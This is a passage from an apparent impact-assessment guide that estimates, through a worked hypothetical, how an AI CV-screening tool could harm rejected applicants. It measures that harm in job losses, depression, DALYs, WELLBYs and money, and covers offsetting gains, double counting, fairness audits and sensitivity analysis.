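An assessor can estimate the harm from published studies, even without records that link an employer's decisions to applicants' later lives. This example uses an imagined tool that screens 100,000 CVs a year for one large employer, whose own recruiters would otherwise read them.

### From 100,000 applicants to years of depression

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied 88,666 applications to a large American company. The company's recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants without interviewing them, and 10 percent of the people they interviewed took a job. At those rates, our employer's recruiters would interview 5,000 people and hire 500. The tool can't have deprived the other 99,500 of a job there, because the recruiters wouldn't have hired them either. The count assumes that the employer hires 500 people with or without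 the tool, and it treats someone as wrongly rejected because of the tool if the recruiters would have hired them.

The number of the 500 that the tool would turn away depends partly on how it compares CVs with jobs. *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026) reports a simulation with 1,000 pairs of CVs and jobs. Software that compared the meaning of the texts missed 8 percent of qualified candidates, while software that matched keywords missed 55 percent. The true figure could be higher. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same recorded interviews, and the scores had a correlation of only 0.43. If such scores follow a bell curve and each side picks its top 5 percent, the tool would reject about 80 percent of the recruiters' choices.

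Some people who miss out on a job already have another one. In the same study, 38 percent of the applicants who completed an interview were unemployed and 30 percent had full-time jobs. The high value below counts everyone without a full-time job, so it overstates the harm to people who work part-time.

The length of the wait is harder to estimate. Americans unemployed in November 2026 had been out of work for an average of 28.1 weeks and a median of 12.6 weeks, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed total and full-time workers by duration of unemployment* (2026). In a steady job market, their average remaining wait would be about as long as the average time they had already waited. But people this employer would have hired probably find other work sooner than most, so the central value is three months. A year earlier the average was 23.7 weeks, so the same tool can do more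 harm in one year than in another.

For health, the pooled follow-up studies described earlier found that unemployment worsens mental health symptoms by 0.19 standard deviations. If 8 percent of people would be depressed even with a job, and symptoms follow a bell curve, a shift of that size raises the share to about 11 percent.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People recruiters would have hired | 500 | 500 | 500 | Rates from Li and colleagues |
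| Share of them the tool rejects | 8% | 55% | 80% | Low and central from the simulation, high calculated from Avery and colleagues |
| Share of those who are out of work | 25% | 38% | 70% | Low assumed, the others from Avery and colleagues |
| Extra months without work | 1 | 3 | 6.5 | Low and central assumed, high from the Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Rise in the share who are depressed | 1 point | 3 points | 10 points | Central calculated from pooled studies, the others assumed |

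Even the inputs from studies come from other employers or other kinds of tool, so using them here is a further assumption. Multiplying them gives:

| Running total | Low | Central | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who lose a job to someone else | 40 | 275 | 400 | 10 |
| Those who stay out of work | 10 | 105 | 280 | 28 |
| Extra months without work, all together | 10 | 314 | 1,820 | 182 |
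| Years of depression, all together | 0.01 | 0.8 | 15 | About 1,800 |

The high estimate starts out ten times the low one and ends up about 1,800 times as large. This exaggerates the uncertainty, because all the inputs are unlikely to be at their highest together. If errors in the inputs are unrelated, an assessor can combine them with an approximate formula:

Combined factor = exp √[(ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …]

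Each *f* is the ratio between an input's high value and its central value, here about 1.5, 1.8, 2.2 and 3.3. Their product is 19, but this method combines them to only 5, which puts the upper end at about 4 years of depression instead of 15. The same method puts the lower end at about 0.06, so the range is still about 60-fold. In a recession, more applicants are out of work and they wait longer, so the errors would be correlated and the true range would be wider.

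### Subtracting the gain to the people hired instead

In the central case, 275 other people get the jobs. If they were as likely to be out of work as those who missed out, and would have waited as long for another job, their gain would cancel the loss.

A tool that predicts employability well may not produce that balance. Avery and colleagues looked up applicants on LinkedIn a year later. Among those who had been unemployed, an AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with about an 8-percentage-point higher chance of having found work, while recruiters' scores showed no clear relationship. Such a tool would tend to give jobs to people who would soon have found one anyway. Suppose the people it hires would otherwise have waited 2.4 months for a job instead of 3. Their gain then offsets 80 percent of the loss, reducing the net harm from 0.8 years of depression to about 0.16.

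The gain could also exceed the loss. The AI tool's top tenth of candidates included more women than the recruiters' top tenth, and 42 percent were Black, Hispanic or from other underrepresented groups, compared with 30 percent for the recruiters. Mshale, citing a review of federal data, reported in late 2025 that unemployed Black women were typically out of work for 14.5 weeks and white men for 9.6. A tool that moved jobs towards people who typically stay unemployed longer could reduce total harm. The calculation therefore assumes the gain is between 50 and 120 percent of the loss.

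This changes which inputs give the lowest answer. A tool that moves few jobs does little harm or good. The lowest answer comes from combining the high values in the table with a gain of 120 percent, in which case the tool prevents about 3 years of depression. If the gain is 50 percent and the other inputs stay the same, the tool causes about 8 years of depression.

The estimate also leaves out effects on jobs at other employers. If the person hired leaves another job, someone unemployed may fill it, while a displaced applicant who stays in their old job doesn't create that opening. Counting only one of these effects would bias the result.

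### Four units, and what each leaves out

An assessor could report months without work, years of depression and deaths separately, or combine some of them into one number. A *disability-adjusted life year* (DALY) is a year of healthy life lost:

DALYs = years lost to early death + years of illness × severity

Severity runs from 0 for perfect health to 1 for death. Assume a severity of 0.4 for depression, a normal death rate of 1.5 per 1,000 people a year, a 20 percent increase while someone is out of work, and 40 years lost per death. The 314 months are about 26 years, so before subtracting anyone's gain:

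Early death: 26 × 0.0015 × 0.2 × 40 = 0.31

Depression: 0.8 × 0.4 = about 0.3

The total is about 0.6 DALYs, or 0.13 after subtracting the 80 percent gain. That is about 46 days of healthy life.

A *wellbeing-adjusted life year* (WELLBY) is a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10, for one person for one year. Frijters and Krekel (2022) put the effect of moving from work into unemployment at −0.46 points in Britain and −0.71 in Germany, with a larger drop at first. Using the British figure:

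26.1 years × 0.46 = 12 WELLBYs lost

12 × (1 − 0.8) = 2.4 WELLBYs net

HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction* gives the UK Treasury's value of £13,000 per WELLBY, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* describes WELLBY valuation as a two-step method in which an analyst estimates the causal effect on life satisfaction and then converts it to money. Any error in the causal estimate carries over into the monetary value.

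| Unit | Net harm, central | Lowest to highest | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate counts | 63 months without work, 0.16 years of depression, 0.002 deaths | −364 to 910 months without work | Gives no overall ranking when two tools harm different domains |
| DALYs | 0.13 | −2.4 to 5.9 | Leaves out lost income unless it makes someone ill |
| WELLBYs | 2.4 | −22 to 54 | People who get used to hardship may report being satisfied |
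| Money | £31,000 | −£280,000 to £700,000 | Suggests that an employer's savings can make up for an applicant's loss |

The highest DALY figure uses Roelfs and colleagues' 63 percent higher death rate, which is probably too high for a causal effect.

The health unit makes the tool look almost harmless because most people who are unhappy out of work don't become clinically ill. The choice of unit might not change how an assessor ranks different tools, but it could change whether they decide hiring software deserves any attention.

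Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, propose a scorecard instead. It builds on Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen's *capabilities approach*, which judges people's well-being by what they are able to do and be. The scorecard can list bodily health, control over one's material circumstances and being treated with dignity, each with its own measure or a written description. In one invented example, a face recognition system saves 2.1 quality-adjusted life years, a measure closely related to the DALY, while its rival saves 1.7. But people rate their privacy discomfort at 7 out of 10 for the first system and 3 for the second. A total based on life years would not show that trade-off.

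The method can miss cross-domain harm. Jenkins and Nericcio advise assessors to choose cases that clearly belong to one domain and then select the capabilities that match its goals. The goals of hiring are to fill posts and give people work, so an assessor following this advice might never include health. It would be safer to start with the whole list and cross off a capability only if the assessor has looked for a plausible chain of effects from the system to that capability and found none.

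### Counting one harm three times

Suppose that an applicant loses £6,000 of income over three months, after benefits, and that the shortage causes an illness worth £600. An economist might value the lost income at £6,600, because the estimate already includes the damage that a lack of money does to health. (These figures are invented.) If an assessor puts all three on a list, the total is:

£6,000 + £600 + £6,600 = £13,200

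The actual harm is £6,600. The assessor has counted both the income and the illness twice.

Adding life satisfaction makes it easier to count the same harm twice. Three months at 0.46 points comes to 0.115 WELLBYs, or about £1,500. Whether to add this to the £6,600 depends on how researchers estimated the 0.46. If they compared people with the same income, the estimate leaves out the lost money and any illness it causes, and the total is £8,100. If they didn't, the £1,500 already includes some of both. The Scottish Government notes that moving into work is associated with higher life satisfaction even after controlling for income, so it is possible to make an estimate that excludes the effect of lost income.

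What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Treasury Green Book and wellbeing* quotes the Treasury's instruction not to count benefits or costs twice. An assessor can follow it by drawing a pathway diagram, like those in health impact assessments, and counting each route from the rejection to a final harm once, at one point on the route. If the value the assessor gives to income already includes health, illness caused by lost income stays in the diagram but is left out of the total. Illness caused by isolation can be added to the total because it comes from a different route.

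### Benefits and people who are already badly off

The same rule should apply to benefits. An assessor should count a benefit only if someone gains compared with having recruiters screen applicants, and should subtract what others lose. The evidence for benefits should be as good as the evidence required for harms.

Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to interviews with an AI voice agent or a human recruiter. Those interviewed by AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review, reports that the number who started work and stayed at least a month rose by 18 percent. If our tool increased hiring by 12 percent, that would be 60 more jobs, worth:

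60 × 0.38 × 0.25 × 0.46 = 2.6 WELLBYs

That would more than cancel the net harm of 2.4. But an offer that another applicant would otherwise have received isn't an additional job. If only 10 of the 60 posts would have stayed empty, the benefit is about 0.4.

Saved time needs the same treatment. Research cited by Li and colleagues found that recruiters spend a median of 31 seconds on a CV, so reading 100,000 CVs takes roughly 860 hours. Aka, Palikot and colleagues tested AI interviews lasting 30 to 40 minutes in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025). Candidates shortlisted with the help of these interviews passed the final human interview 17.5 to 20 percentage points more often, but three-quarters of the applicants invited to an AI interview never completed it. If our employer invited all 100,000 applicants and 25,000 finished, those 25,000 would spend about 14,600 hours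 on their interviews. An assessment that counted only the recruiters' time would show a saving, even though the process took far more time overall.

So far, a point of life satisfaction counts equally whoever loses it. An assessor might decide that it matters more when the person is already badly off, and give it double weight. Suppose half of the people who lose jobs are badly off, but only a quarter of those hired instead. The average weights are 1.5 and 1.25:

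Weighted harm = 12 × 1.5 − 9.6 × 1.25 = 6 WELLBYs

The net harm rises from 2.4 to 6. If the shares were reversed, it would fall to 0.6, because the weights apply to gains as well as losses. Doubling is a moral choice that no study can settle, so the assessor should publish the result with and without it. If the calculation already includes longer waits for poorer applicants, the weight shouldn't also adjust for those waits, because that would count them twice.

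### What an audit of the same tool would report

Suppose that the tool also changes who gets interviews in the way a standard prediction model would have done in Li and colleagues' study. There, 13 percent of applicants were Black or Hispanic. They received 9.4 percent of interviews from recruiters and would have received 4.2 percent from the model. For our 100,000 applicants:

| | Recruiters | Tool |
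|---|---|---|
| Black and Hispanic applicants interviewed | 470 of 13,000 (3.6%) | 210 of 13,000 (1.6%) |
| Other applicants interviewed | 4,530 of 87,000 (5.2%) | 4,790 of 87,000 (5.5%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.69 | 0.29 |

Both methods fail the four-fifths rule, the tool by a much wider margin. Black and Hispanic applicants lose 260 interviews and, at one hire per ten interviews, 26 jobs. That is a loss to them of about 1.1 WELLBYs, but other applicants gain the same jobs, so the loss largely cancels out in the total. An employer that published only the total could call the tool nearly harmless and leave out the discrimination.

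An audit can also miss harm. If a tool rejected people with long gaps in their work history at the same rate in every racial group, its impact ratio by race would be 1, even though the jobs would go to people who needed them less. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of about 497,000 records from a public employment service that found differences by age and salary despite overall parity. Auditors could also compare applicants by employment status, though employers would have to collect that information.

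The employer may be able to have both better hiring and fairer access. Li and colleagues also tested a model that gave extra credit to unusual CVs, so that it could learn from the results. It would have given 24.3 percent of interviews to Black and Hispanic applicants. Of all the applicants it chose, 27 percent would have been hired, compared with 32 percent for the standard model and 10 percent for recruiters. When a fairer design brings most of the benefit, an assessor shouldn't use that benefit to excuse the less fair design.

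### Which input matters most

To see which input matters most, an assessor can change one at a time and leave the others at their central values. The starting point is a net harm of 2.4 WELLBYs.

| Input | Range tried | Net WELLBYs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Share of would-be hires the tool rejects | 8% to 80% | 0.3 to 3.5 |
| Share who are out of work | 25% to 70% | 1.6 to 4.4 |
| Extra months without work | 1 to 6.5 | 0.8 to 5.2 |
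| Drop in life satisfaction | 0.2 (assumed) to 0.71 | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Gain to those hired instead | 120% to 50% of the loss | −2.4 to 6.0 |

The gain to the people hired instead has the widest range, and it is the only input that can change the result from a net harm to a net benefit. It is also the input that lacks a direct estimate. Finding out who gets the jobs and how long they would otherwise have waited for one would help more than further research on unemployment and depression.

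*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* describes an experiment in which an algorithm randomly overrode the choices of a company's screeners. Our employer could do something similar. When the tool and the recruiters select different people to interview, the employer would choose between them at random, then find out how long the unemployed people who weren't chosen stay out of work. If those the recruiters selected stay out of work longer than those the tool selected, the tool is moving jobs away from people who need them more.

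To detect a difference between 3 months and 2.4, assuming that waits vary with a standard deviation of 3 months, the employer would need this many unemployed people in each losing group:

(2.8² × 2 × 3²) ÷ 0.6² = about 390

If the tool disagreed with recruiters about 55 percent of their 5,000 choices, there would be 2,750 draws. About 1,375 people on each side would lose, and about 520 of them would be unemployed. Avery and colleagues matched about 80 percent of applicants to LinkedIn profiles, which would leave about 420. One large employer could therefore do the study in about a year, whereas a study of depression would need far more people. The result would be approximate, because only a tenth of the people interviewed would have got a job, and people who don't update their profiles may look unemployed. Tax records would be better if the employer had a legal way to use them.

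### When to describe a harm instead

Even after choosing where to stop the chain, an assessor may find a link that nobody has measured. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) reports that job seekers found automated rejection dehumanizing and felt that it undermined their self-worth. This harm could reach many of the 95,000 people the tool rejects, including those who would never have got a job there. Suppose that rejection by software instead of a recruiter lowers each person's life satisfaction by 0.01 points for one week:

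95,000 × 0.01 ÷ 52 = 18 WELLBYs

This is more than seven times the net harm from lost jobs, and it depends entirely on an invented number. If the true figure were 0.001, the result would be about 2. It would be zero if people minded a recruiter's rejection just as much. The assessor should describe this harm in words, including who reported it, how many people it might affect and what questions a survey could include.

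A doubtful causal chain can still be worth calculating if it gives a useful upper limit. With every input at its high value, and before subtracting anyone's gain, the tool would cause about 0.14 deaths a year, or one every seven years. That figure is too uncertain to publish as a forecast, but it makes it very hard to believe that this one tool kills dozens of people a year. For a vendor whose software screens 10 million people in the same way, the limit would be about 14 deaths a year, high enough to justify finding out who gets the jobs.
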